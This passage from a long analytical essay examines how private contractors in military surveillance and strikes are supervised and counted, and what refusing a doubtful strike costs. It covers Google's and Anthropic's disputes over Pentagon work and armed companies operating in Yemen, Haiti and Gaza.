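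The commission studied reconstruction, logistics and security, where the typical failure was an unneeded building or an unchecked bill. It didn't study drone video. Its findings are good evidence that supervision through the contracting officer can fail when the workload is heavy, but analysts in Florida worked at a permanent base, where that supervision was probably under less strain than in Kabul.

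Officials are supposed to rate companies' performance and use the ratings when they award later contracts. Daniel Gordon, a former head of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that officials avoid criticising companies because criticism invites litigation. As a result, he said, "everyone's ok, no-one's outstanding", which makes the system "completely meaningless".

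The commission's evidence supports Gordon, though "completely" may be too strong. The commission found that agencies often did not do the assessments, and that companies' appeals distracted contracting officers and discouraged candid assessments. It wanted companies to be able to respond to a rating but not appeal it.

Even honest ratings would do little about an individual analyst, because they apply to the company. A company with poor ratings may lose the next contract, but analysts at Hurlburt Field commonly moved to whichever company won the work, so a poor analyst could stay on. A stronger sanction is to bar the company from all federal contracts, but the commission found that agencies in war zones sometimes settled for an administrative agreement instead. Budget limits were also cutting the analysts' pay. Mary Blackwell, whose company supplied some of them, said that it had fallen by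 15 to 20 per cent since mandatory caps on defence spending took effect in 2013. One contractor said this was driving good analysts away.

### Contractors with raw surveillance data

In surveillance, poor supervision can also give contractors access to information they should not have. The clearest public example comes from an April 2017 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which reviews how US agencies handle the communications they intercept. Much of the opinion concerns Section 702, a law that lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. This collection also picks up Americans' messages, so each agency has "minimization procedures" that limit who may see the raw material and how they may use it.

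In March 2016 Justice Department reviewers discovered that the FBI had given raw intercepts to an organisation "largely staffed by private contractors". The published opinion redacts the organisation's name. The FBI apparently wanted help with analysis. Its procedures let it share raw data with another federal agency for technical or linguistic help under certain restrictions, but it had not applied those restrictions. The contractors could see far more than they needed to answer the FBI's requests, and they kept their access after finishing the work. The FBI ended that access in April.

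The court described no misconduct by the contractors, who had trained on the procedures, kept the data on FBI systems and passed none of it on. The fault was the FBI's, and the court thought it seemed to result from "deliberate decisionmaking", because the agencies had a written agreement specifically for the arrangement. Nobody told the court about the arrangement until 2016.

In a separate violation, the FBI gave raw Section 702 data to a body that was not a federal agency. No federal agency directly supervised or controlled the people who worked with the data, so the government accepted that the provision on helping agencies didn't cover them. The first group of contractors had worked in a federal building under supervision, and the government seems to have regarded giving them data as giving it to an agency. The court did not decide whether that was right, because the disclosure had broken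 the rules anyway.

If the government's view is correct, supervision can determine whether a contractor legally counts as part of the agency he works for. Surveillance rules then give an agency a reason to supervise its contractors closely, while purchasing rules give it a reason not to. The FBI can avoid this conflict because Congress lets it sign personal services contracts that directly support its intelligence missions, according to OpenJurist's *50 USC 409b*. But the first group already had supervisors, and that did not prevent the violation. The Justice Department found it while reviewing how the FBI applied its minimization procedures.

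The court was troubled by the FBI's "apparent disregard" of the rules and ordered a report on any similar cases. It still approved the FBI's procedures, judging the violations in the context of the whole programme.

### What Congress and the public can count

Contract records show whom the government paid and how much, except for classified contracts. They contain little information about how many people a company sent or who supervised them. Other records include headcounts but have large gaps.

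| Record | Who sees it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's yearly inventory of contracted services | Congress and the public | Contracts of $3 million or less; some classified staff |
| Central Command's quarterly count of contractors | Congress and the public | Anyone working outside the region, including analysts in Florida |
| The intelligence agencies' yearly inventory of "core" contractors | Congress, through briefings and reports; the totals are classified | Reliable figures; work that could influence decisions |

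The most thorough public audit of the last of these is *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. It examined eight civilian agencies and offices, including the CIA and the FBI, and defined "core" contractors as those who work alongside government staff and do similar work. It compared 287 inventory records with the underlying contract documents.

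For 37 per cent of the records, the agencies had not kept the documents needed to confirm how many people worked on the contract. For 40 per cent, GAO found no evidence to support the stated reason for using contractors, such as a need for unusual expertise. The agencies also counted staff differently. On one contract, an agency that used invoiced hours reported the equivalent of 16 full-time staff, while another agency's method, based on estimated hours, would have given 27.

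Intelligence officials had told Congress that the number of core contractors at these agencies fell by about 30 per cent between 2009 and 2011, but GAO could not confirm this. Much of the reported fall came from new definitions and better computer systems, and one agency had stopped counting its help-desk staff. The agencies withheld some sensitive contracts, so the sample was not statistically representative, but the withheld contracts are unlikely to be the best documented. Only the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security had policies that generally met the procurement office's requirements for contractors who might influence decisions.

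Outsiders learn even less, because GAO's public report leaves out the numbers and costs that appear in its classified version. Nextgov's *Does the intelligence community have a handle on its contractor workforce?* (2014) quotes a senior intelligence official telling a Senate hearing on the audit that there "isn't a right number" of core contractors. She was probably right, but without reliable figures Congress can't tell whether a given number is too many.

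The Pentagon publishes more about its contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the inventory's total for fiscal year 2024 at the equivalent of about 400,620 full-time contractors, including 76,666 for the Air Force and 4,062 for Special Operations Command. Central Command reported about 20,356 contractors in its region in early 2025, but there is no matching public count of government personnel in the region. Africa Command, which hired the company-run drone service ARIES, has no equivalent report, and the Congressional Research Service suggested Congress might want one.

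### Whether a rising ratio would break oversight

Laura Dickinson, a specialist in military contracting, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that there were "tremendous pressures" to increase the ratio of contractors to government personnel. If the ratio grew sharply, she said, oversight could easily break down and the ban on contractors making targeting decisions "could become meaningless".

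The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan give her argument some support, because the number of contractors there multiplied while the staff managing their contracts barely grew. But what mattered was the ratio of contractors to people able to check their work, and that ratio can worsen even when the overall share of contractors hardly changes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shift has 3 contractors and 21 airmen, and that 6 of the airmen read video well enough to catch a contractor's mistake. That is two competent checkers for each contractor. If the Air Force adds 3 more contractors, there is one checker for each, and contractors make up 22 per cent of the shift. If 3 of the experienced airmen leave instead, there is also one checker for each contractor, but contractors make up 14 per cent of the shift. Someone who tracked only the contractors' share would worry much more about the first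 change, although both changes halve the number of checkers per contractor.

A low share of contractors does not guarantee proper supervision. Contractors were a small minority of Air Force analysts in 2010, but the primary screener over Uruzgan was a contractor. Under ARIES, companies supply both the aircraft and the analysts, so contractors may make up close to 100 per cent of the service. Proper supervision there depends on how many government analysts review what the service produces, and how carefully they do so.

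The Defense Department's civilian workforce has been shrinking. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the department had just over 793,000 civilian employees in January 2025 and about 771,000 that September, a fall of less than 3 per cent. The department had approved about 53,200 applications for deferred resignation and frozen most hiring. The effect on oversight depends on who left. GAO reported that some parts of the department found their remaining staff strained, and that the department had no plan to assess what it had learned from the cuts. A year earlier, GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2025) had found that the department did not effectively monitor whether companies were tracking government property in their care, a much easier task than judging whether officers supervise analysts well.

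The regulation requires agencies to assign "sufficient" qualified employees to oversee contractors whose work can influence decisions, but it gives no number, and nobody has published what would be sufficient for a drone unit. To find out, Congress would need to know, for each unit and shift, how many contractors held which jobs, how many government staff on duty could do those jobs, and how often one of them checked an observation before the crew acted on it. It would also need to know which errors came to light later, both when the ratio of qualified government staff to contractors was low and when it was high. Dickinson proposed adding drone contractors to Central Command's quarterly reports, which would be a start, but those reports cover only people physically in the region and would not have counted John.

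## What refusing costs an officer, an employee and a firm

Close supervision can catch an analyst's mistake, but it doesn't help when the supervisor wants the wrong answer. Someone then has to refuse. A company's employee sometimes has more to lose by refusing than an officer does, but an officer two years short of a pension can have far more to lose.

### Five responses to a doubtful strike

Suppose a commander wants to strike a compound tonight, and an analyst doubts that the men inside are fighters. The analyst could stay silent, object but leave the decision to the commander, or refuse to confirm the target. He could also resign, or report the matter to someone outside the unit, such as an inspector general or a member of Congress.

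People who stay silent or object seldom suffer much for it on the day. Objecting was part of the job for the military lawyer at Kandahar who advised against the Uruzgan strike, but the primary screener thought it wasn't her place. Resigning is harder on the person who does it and may achieve less, because someone with fewer doubts may fill the vacancy. Refusing withholds something the strike needs, at least until the commander finds someone else to supply it.

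An officer who wilfully disobeys a superior's lawful order risks up to five years in prison and dismissal from the service, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. But an officer whose job is to judge whether a target meets the rules isn't disobeying when she finds that it doesn't. Her superior can usually make the decision himself or send it to someone else. She is more likely to receive a poor evaluation or miss a promotion than to face trial. She also can't simply resign, because her service has to accept her resignation and may hold her to the years she owes in return for training.

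A company's employee in the United States normally commits no crime by refusing or walking out. His employer may fire him, and John told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that knowing "you can get fired" motivated contractors. Dismissal can also end his access to secret work, because he can use a security clearance only while an employer needs him to have one. If no other employer takes it up within about two years, he normally needs a new background investigation. Officials can also revoke a clearance, and judges have been very reluctant to review their reasons since a 1988 Supreme Court decision.

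Some retired officers are a partial exception. Schaub and Franke point out in *Contractors as Military Professionals?* that the Uniform Code of Military Justice still binds retirees who draw military retired pay. Such a retiree working for a company at Hurlburt Field could in theory be court-martialed, though it is hard to imagine this happening over a refusal to confirm a target.

| Response | Likely cost to an Air Force officer | Likely cost to a company's employee in Florida |
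|---|---|---|
| Staying silent | None at first | None at first |
| Objecting | Perhaps a worse evaluation | Perhaps a complaint to his employer |
| Refusing | A new post or a stalled career; a court-martial if she disobeys a lawful order | Dismissal, and perhaps the loss of his clearance |
| Resigning | A wait for permission; no monthly pension before 20 years | Lost pay; a lapsed clearance if he finds no similar job |
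| Reporting | Illegal reprisals, with no right to sue over them | Illegal reprisals, with a right to sue in some cases |

### What a pension does to the comparison

Most service members who leave before completing 20 years get no monthly pension. Under the older of two systems, those who serve 20 years get half the average basic pay of their three best-paid years, adjusted for inflation, for life. Those who joined in 2018 or later get 40 per cent instead. The government also pays up to 5 per cent of their basic pay into a savings account, and they can keep most of it if they leave early.

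A 40-year-old Air Force major with 18 years' service, under the older pension system, earns about $10,500 a month in basic pay in 2026. If she stays until she is 42, that rate of pay would give her a pension of about $63,000 a year, or $2.5 million in today's money if she lives to 82. A court-martial that dismissed her now would cost her the pension and the next two years' basic pay, about $2.8 million altogether.

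An analyst whose company pays him $100,000 a year, an invented salary, loses about $33,000 if the company dismisses him for refusing and he finds similar work after four months. He keeps his retirement savings. On these figures, the major's average loss from refusing is greater than the analyst's $33,000 if refusing carries more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of dismissal from the service.

The analyst instead loses more than the major if he loses his clearance and her superiors only block her promotion. If he can then earn only $60,000 a year for the next 20 years, he loses $800,000. She probably keeps her pension, because the law generally lets an officer that close to qualifying stay until she does. A captain with six years' service risks even less if her commander only moves her to another desk.

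The financial risk of refusing also depends on the analyst's work history. If he retired from the military after 20 years, he already has a pension to live on while he looks for work. Refusing might ruin an analyst who left the Air Force after six years and has no other trade.

### Protection for people who report

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing much more than people who refuse to take part in it. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act bars reprisals against service members who take a concern to Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command. A member who faces reprisal can complain to an inspector general, and a board can correct her record, but she generally can't sue for damages.

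On paper, an employee of a defence company has a stronger remedy than an officer. The law covers reports of gross mismanagement of a defence contract, a breach of law related to one, or a substantial danger to public health or safety. He too starts by complaining to an inspector general. If the Pentagon turns him down or takes too long, he can sue the company in federal court, ask for a jury, and win back his job and lost pay.

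That law does not cover employees of intelligence contractors when their report concerns an intelligence agency's activities. They had little statutory protection against dismissal until 2018, when Congress barred agencies and companies from punishing them for reports to approved recipients. Congress left enforcement to the executive branch, so they can take a complaint to inspectors general and a review panel but not to a jury. An analyst like John might struggle to tell which law covered him, since the intelligence community includes parts of the Air Force as well as the CIA.

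None of these laws protects someone who gives classified documents to a journalist. Daniel Hale, an Air Force intelligence analyst who later became a contractor, received a 45-month prison sentence in 2021 for giving a reporter documents about drone strikes.

Refusals in the kill chain are mostly about evidence, which leaves a larger gap in legal protection. A dispute over whether a man is carrying a rifle doesn't usually reveal a breach of the law, so an analyst who loses his job for refusing to confirm the rifle has little to report. Florida forbids many private employers from punishing an employee who refuses to take part in the employer's illegal practices, but it is doubtful whether that law applies on a federal base, or when the practice is the Air Force's rather than the company's.

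All three groups also depend on inspectors general. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. The statutes did not change, but they are less useful to an employee who doubts that the office receiving his complaint is independent.

### What contractors say about their motives

The main survey of contractors' attitudes gives only modest support to the idea that they work mainly for money. People who do might be expected to give way more easily when a refusal threatens their pay. For the survey, *Attitudes, Values and Professional Self-Conceptions of Private Security Contractors in Iraq*, Franke and von Boemcken (2011) questioned American police officers who had worked for security companies in conflict regions. About three-quarters had trained or advised others, and under a third had done fighting or protection work.

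The big security companies declined to take part, so the researchers surveyed members of an alumni association. Its president emailed about 1,400 of them in spring 2009. Of these, 355 answered at least some questions and 223 answered all of them. Each respondent ranked nine possible motives for joining a company. Only 25 per cent put earning more money in their top three, compared with 75 per cent for new challenges and 65 per cent for helping others.

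Nearly all of them endorsed the industry's ethical code, but just under half agreed that "one should take action only when it is morally right", and about a third disagreed. This statement is probably the closest to the question of refusal, but the answers are hard to interpret. Someone might disagree because he would do wrong for pay, or because he thinks a police officer must sometimes act before he is sure. The statement also belonged to a set that measured a single trait rather poorly.

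Franke and von Boemcken warned that people's self-image may not match their conduct. Their respondents also chose to take part, and most had probably gone abroad on leave from a police job at home. Someone with a police job to return to would have lost less by quitting than a full-time video analyst would.

Schaub and Franke compared the same respondents with 160 military officers, most of them from the Air Force. Sixty-two per cent of the officers thought using contractors in combat roles was incompatible with the military's ethos, compared with 27 per cent of the contractors. Schaub and Franke did not publish a matching ranking of the officers' motives, so the survey doesn't show whether contractors care more about money than officers do.

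The analysts who spoke to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism were fewer, but they did the relevant work. John said that a contractor was "not as invested in the unit" and that his motives would be "more selfish". He was partly talking about time. In the military he had gone months without a day off, and when he got one he might have had to clean the bathroom. He didn't sound indifferent to the people on his screen, though, and said that the fear of getting an innocent man killed was "a motivation to play as safely as I can".

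The pay cuts after 2013 fell on analysts like him because, as one supplier explained, the government sets military pay and could save only on contracts. A smaller salary gives an analyst less to lose by refusing. But the analysts with the best prospects elsewhere, who risk the least by refusing, are the most likely to leave when pay falls. Those who stay may be more afraid of dismissal.

### Blame and hired agents in the laboratory

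*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) describes three experiments in which participants called principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. Agents competed to be hired and risked losing the work to someone less generous if they shared too much, so principals did not need to tell them to be selfish.

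A company whose analysts often refused could lose its contract in much the same way. But a commander usually wants accurate information as well as agreement, because hitting the wrong truck leaves the intended target in place. The principals in the experiment had no comparable financial reason to want a generous agent.

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) examined who gets blamed for an unfair choice when it can be delegated. Students at two Zurich universities played in groups of four, with a decision-maker, a possible delegate and two recipients. The decision-maker could give everyone five points, choose an unfair split that gave himself and the delegate nine each and the recipients one each, or leave the choice to the delegate. In some sessions, one of the recipients could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

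When the decision-maker chose the unfair split himself, recipients penalised him by an average of 4.27 points. When he delegated and the delegate chose it, they penalised him by an average of only 1.31 points and the delegate by 3.96. Decision-makers seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent of them delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. In another version, the decision-maker could get the unfair split only by delegating. This made his motive easier to suspect, but his average penalty was still only 1.53 points.

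Some delegates acted against the decision-maker's interest. In the main sessions with punishment, 12 of the 20 delegates who were given the choice picked the fair split. In the sessions without punishment, five of six picked the unfair one. This fits the idea that legal liability would make a company's analysts more careful, although six delegates are far too few to establish it.

The experiments apply only loosely to targeting. The Zurich delegates had to pick one of the two splits, so they couldn't refuse to decide. They also held the formal power to decide, which US law denies to contractors. The students were playing for about $20, and nobody could lose a career or a life. *Shifting the Blame* mentions that clients may hire management consultants, who only advise, partly to take the blame, but it did not test that arrangement.

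*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* raises the more basic objection that earlier games had never directly measured whether players thought an unequal split was blameworthy. The penalties in Zurich suggest that many did, but some players may have imposed them out of annoyance at getting one point. These studies suggest that hiring someone else to choose can shift blame and that competition can make agents more selfish without anyone ordering it, but their percentages cannot be applied to a targeting cell.

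*Receiving credit* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2023) found that participants rewarded a person more for making a fair decision herself than for delegating it to someone who then made it. An approver who refuses a bad strike might hope for similar credit, but few people outside her unit will hear of a strike that didn't happen.

### Google and Anthropic

A company can refuse on behalf of thousands of employees. Google worked on image recognition for Project Maven in 2017 and 2018, under a contract worth little money for a company of its size. Thousands of its employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

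Maven continued without Google. Several companies shared the work, although people often describe Palantir as Google's replacement. In 2018 Google also promised not to develop artificial intelligence for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

Anthropic refused under much heavier pressure. Its terms for national security work barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused on the 26th.

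On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The exclusion also affected other contractors that had built Claude into their work for the department, so Anthropic put its business with those companies at risk by refusing one contract term.

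Two courts have since reached conflicting conclusions. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's negotiating position, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny.

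The government has a serious case. A commander who relies on a model in the middle of an operation has reason to worry if the supplier can change how the model behaves. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a company decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. But if the government can treat a supplier as a security risk after it refuses a contract term, the government can exclude almost any vendor that refuses one.

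Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its warning that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic's supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

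The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### One company's veto or many people's

A company's refusal can cover far more cases than an analyst's, but it is much less precise. Anthropic refused two broad kinds of use and did not examine individual targets. Maven has used Claude to help analysts search through detections. Neither refusal clearly rules this out as long as a person decides what to attack. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike on the school at Minab, because people approved it.

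Suppose that an unlawful strike needs the agreement of ten people, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will refuse. If only one company can veto the strike, and it has the same one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance of a refusal falls to 10 per cent. To give the same protection as the ten people, the company would need about a 65 per cent chance of refusing.

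In practice the ten approvers would not be independent. If nine of them wait to see what the most senior one does, they add very little. Adding approvers may even make each one less careful. The economist Ernesto Reuben cites growing evidence that people are more likely to behave selfishly or antisocially when they act together than when they act alone, perhaps because each feels less responsible. Two approvers who know that a strike depends on them could be a better safeguard than ten who assume somebody else has checked.

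A veto is more effective when the person or company holding it is hard to replace. A commander may be able to replace an analyst within one shift, while the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude. A large company can also afford months in court, which few analysts could. But a few executives can withdraw a company's veto for everyone, as Google's did with the promise about weapons, whereas ten analysts would each have to change their minds.

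A company's willingness to refuse may depend on its employees. Google gave up its Maven contract after thousands of employees objected and some resigned. Those employees were mostly engineers with good prospects elsewhere, and Google had plenty of other work for them. A company that depends on staffing contracts has less reason to listen to analysts who object, because dismissing them is easier than replacing its main customer.

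## Armed companies that carry out strikes and security operations for states

Company analysts working for US forces passed their judgements to someone in uniform, who decided whether to attack. Other governments have paid companies to carry out the attacks as well. The American rule that reserves strike decisions for government personnel applies only to work the US government buys, so it did not limit what the United Arab Emirates could hire companies to do in Yemen or what Haiti's government could hire them to do in its capital. Companies in Yemen and Haiti came much closer to running the whole operation, and it is often hard to establish who chose a target and who had to approve it.

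### Spear's target cards

In 2015 the UAE was fighting in Yemen's civil war as part of a Saudi-led coalition. Abraham Golan, a Hungarian-Israeli security contractor, and Isaac Gilmore, a former US Navy SEAL, offered the Emiratis a team to kill selected people. They described the deal in BuzzFeed News' *American Mercenaries Were Hired To Assassinate Politicians In The Middle East*. Their company, Spear Operations Group, would receive $1.5 million a month plus bonuses for successful killings, and would carry out the first operation at half price.

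The Emirati government chose the targets. On the way to Yemen, a uniformed Emirati officer handed the team 23 cards, each with a name, a face and a few details, such as the coordinates of a house. BuzzFeed News obtained one card, which bore the insignia of the UAE's Presidential Guard. The card included no reason for killing the man and no information about what group he belonged to. Gilmore said the list included clerics, outright terrorists and members of Al-Islah, an Islamist party that had won more than a fifth of the vote in Yemen's last parliamentary election, but conceded that he couldn't be sure.

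Golan and Gilmore had asked to receive the list from uniformed officers and to be given places in the Emirati armed forces. Golan said this was "for juridical reasons". The UAE made him a colonel and made Gilmore, who had left the US Navy as a petty officer, a lieutenant colonel. Pratt (2018), in *What Should We Make of Elite American Mercenaries in Yemen?*, described the ranks as legal cover. They probably gave little protection, because a soldier's immunity extends only to lawful acts of war, and killing a politician who takes no part in the fighting is not one.

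The first target was Anssaf Ali Mayo, a member of parliament who led Al-Islah in the port city of Aden. Spear's men learned his routine from Emirati informants, considered five or six ways to attack him, and decided to attach a shrapnel bomb to the door of his party's headquarters. One of Spear's leaders said the bomb was supposed to "kill everybody in that office". Gilmore drew the plan on the floor of a tent, briefed his colleagues and burned it. An Emirati soldier drove the car, but Gilmore did not mention any Emirati officer reviewing the plan. The UAE had chosen Mayo as a target, but Spear seems to have decided on its own to kill whoever was meeting him as well.

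The bomb went off on 29 December 2015, minutes after Mayo had gone home. A colleague had warned him that a disturbance near a bank might close the roads, as Lucas reported in *Yemeni politician says former U.S. soldiers tried to kill him* (2026).

Some people refused to work for Spear. Gilmore said many of the soldiers he approached found the job too "gray". Gilmore himself took it partly because he had no military pension to lose. Spear still assembled a dozen men, most of them former French Foreign Legionnaires who cost about $10,000 a month each, compared with $25,000 for an American.

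Golan also said he later declined to pursue people on the Emiratis' list who had no connection to Al-Islah or any other group. BuzzFeed News could not verify this. If it is true, the only check on the government's choice of targets was Golan, whose company earned a bonus for each successful killing and who believed he could recognise a terrorist after a week or two of surveillance. Gilmore admitted that a target might simply have been someone the Emirati crown prince disliked.

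The killings continued after Spear's men stopped carrying them out. According to a 2024 BBC investigation, the Americans had become too conspicuous in Aden, so they trained Emirati officers, who then trained Yemenis. The human rights group Reprieve investigated 160 killings in Yemen between 2015 and 2018 and found that only 23 of the dead had links to terrorism. One man told the BBC that he was offered release from an Emirati prison if he killed a senior politician, and that he refused. The UAE denies targeting people without links to terrorism, and nobody has established how many of the 160 killings Spear carried out.

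In December 2025 Mayo sued Golan, Gilmore and a third Spear man, Dale Comstock, in a federal court in California. The Center for Justice and Accountability, which represents him, lists the case as active on its page *U.S. Mercenaries* and says that the US government has never investigated Spear. Mayo brought his claims under the Alien Tort Statute, which the Supreme Court narrowed in June 2026 in *Cisco*, the decision that undid the Abu Ghraib verdict. His suit will probably fail for the same reason unless his lawyers can find another legal ground.

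### Vectus Global in Haiti

Since March 2025, a government task force in Haiti has been attacking criminal gangs with small explosive drones. A pilot wearing a headset that shows the drone's view steers the drone until it explodes. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé hired Vectus Global for the campaign. The company is headed by Erik Prince, who founded the security company Blackwater. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026), a report from Port-au-Prince, puts the number of foreign contractors at almost 200.

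The public does not know who chooses the targets. Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) describes a task force of Haitian police officers and company personnel. The Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, reported that the task force operates under Vectus's supervision. US contracting rules try to preserve the opposite relationship, in which government officials supervise contractors. A spokesperson for the UN human rights office said that "some, or even most" of the strikes could be described as targeted killings of people identified in advance, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Haiti UN Human Rights report*.

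It is also unclear who must approve a strike. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to say who operates the drones and under what legal framework. In Foreign Policy In Focus, the Haitian writer Jean Ryl Antenor asked who verifies the intelligence and who authorises the attacks, and urged the government to publish its agreement with Vectus. Sources also differ on the length of the deal. Coto (2025), in *Gang violence in Haiti is so bad*, reported a one-year agreement to quell the violence, while Canada-Haiti's *Erik Prince’s Mercenaries Wage Deadly War on Haiti’s Poor* gives ten years. The longer figure may include a later role in collecting customs duties, which Prince has said his company will help to design.

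The United States had some say over the company's role, though apparently not over each strike. The Star-Telegram reported that Washington approved the hiring, and HaitiLibre, a Haitian news site, reported that the State Department has licensed Vectus's work. The State Department said in 2018 that it had never authorised a company to supply combat troops or mercenaries to another country. That may no longer be true, depending on what the licence covers.

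No member of the task force has publicly described refusing a strike. This is weak evidence that nobody has refused one, since the government won't say who could refuse.

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026) lists 43 adults and 17 children among the civilian dead. BINUH, the UN's office in Haiti, has published separate quarterly counts in *Gang violence in Haiti continues to spread beyond the capital*, *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) and *Haiti* (2026).

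| Period | People outside the gangs whom BINUH counted as killed or injured |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | At least 39, by drones |
| October to December 2025 | 32, by drones and gunfire from helicopters |
| April to June 2026 | 9, six of them children, by drones |

Il Post divided the deaths by the number of attacks and got almost nine per drone, compared with usually one in Ukraine. The number per drone may be lower, because Human Rights Watch counted operations, and one operation can involve several drones. The average also doesn't show how much harm a single mistake can do. In September 2025 a strike in the Simon Pelé district killed ten people who were not gang members, nine of them children aged between three and twelve. This seems to be the strike the Star-Telegram describes, in which a drone missed its target at a gang leader's birthday party. The nine children would be more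 than half of the children in Human Rights Watch's count.

The number of civilian deaths may be much higher. Relatives of the dead and gang members told Il Post that the company had killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have a reason to describe their dead as civilians, and the government has a reason to describe dead civilians as gang members. Investigations could settle some of these cases, but BINUH said in its report on late 2025 that it had no information that the authorities had opened any.

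The campaign has had some success. The drones helped the police retake a telecommunications tower in the hills above the capital, and a clergyman told Il Post that they had also helped capture a strategic checkpoint near Kenscoff, a rural district to the south. He doubted that the police had enough people to hold what they took. On the night of 23 August 2026, gangs attacked Kenscoff and killed at least 47 people. Prince had told Reuters that he expected to regain control of major roads and territory within about a year. His test was whether someone could drive an ordinary car from Port-au-Prince to the northern city of Cap-Haïtien without gangs stopping it. Antenor wrote that after 17 months ordinary Haitians still couldn't make that drive.

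The strikes were continuing as of 2 December 2026, but they had slowed because gangs had left some of the central districts that the task force hit most often. Salvadoran troops who arrived in late October were also using explosive drones. The Trump administration plans to strengthen its ties with Vectus, according to Common Dreams, and a Democratic congressman has said he is increasing his scrutiny of the company.

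### Guards and cameras at Gaza's food sites

The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private organisation backed by Israel and the United States, began distributing food in Gaza in late May 2025. It hired two American companies, Safe Reach Solutions to run the sites and UG Solutions to supply armed guards. No government hired them, although the US government approved $30 million for the foundation in June. Nobody had asked the companies to attack anyone, so the decisions that mattered were a guard's choice to fire and an analyst's choice to identify someone.

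In July the Associated Press published the accounts of two contractors, who said that colleagues had thrown stun grenades at hungry crowds and fired live rounds, at times towards people. One of them also described a control room where American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched the sites on camera. He said that some cameras used facial recognition, and that when they identified someone already in the system, the person's name and age appeared on the screen. The soldiers took notes and compared the information with their own drone footage. The contractor also said that Safe Reach Solutions had told staff to photograph anyone who looked "out of place".

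If his account is right, the company's analysts helped single people out, and Israeli soldiers made any decisions about them. The Associated Press could not confirm how the system worked and did not link any identification to an arrest or a strike. Safe Reach Solutions denied gathering intelligence. It said guards had fired live rounds in scattered incidents, into the ground and away from civilians.

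Anthony Aguilar, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who had worked for UG Solutions, spoke under his own name. He told the BBC that he had seen Israeli forces and American contractors commit war crimes. The foundation called his claims false and said UG Solutions had dismissed him for misconduct, but Aguilar said he had resigned. He spoke out after he had left, and the sites stayed open until the ceasefire that October.

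By mid-August 2025 the UN human rights office had counted 1,760 Palestinians killed while seeking aid since late May, 994 of them near the foundation's sites. It attributed most of the killings to the Israeli military, so the figures give little indication of how many people the guards shot. The foundation announced in November that it was ending its work.

### Comparing companies with police and soldiers

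The Haitian figures allow a rough comparison between a company and a state force fighting the same enemy. BINUH counted 789 people killed or injured in police ground operations between October and December 2025, of whom 147 (about 19 per cent) did not belong to gangs. Subtracting those 789 from BINUH's total for all operations against gangs leaves 590 people killed or injured from the air, where Vectus was involved. Of these, 32 (about 5 per cent) did not belong to gangs.

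Part of the difference may be real, because a drone pilot can watch the target until the last moment, while police in a gunfight hit bystanders with stray bullets. But BINUH's staff have limited access to the affected areas, and they acknowledged that they could not always determine the ages of young people killed. A man killed in a drone strike on a gang's street can easily be counted as a gang member. The comparison is also as much between weapons as between employers, because Haitian police might do equally well with the same drones.

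Statistical studies can't easily isolate the effect of private forces on civilian deaths, because governments often hire companies when a war is going badly, and such wars may kill more civilians whoever fights them. The political scientists Seden Akcinaroglu and Elizabeth Radziszewski studied African civil wars between 1990 and 2008 and found that the more intense wars tended to end sooner when several companies competed for a government's business. Their explanation was that a company with rivals has to perform well to keep its contract.

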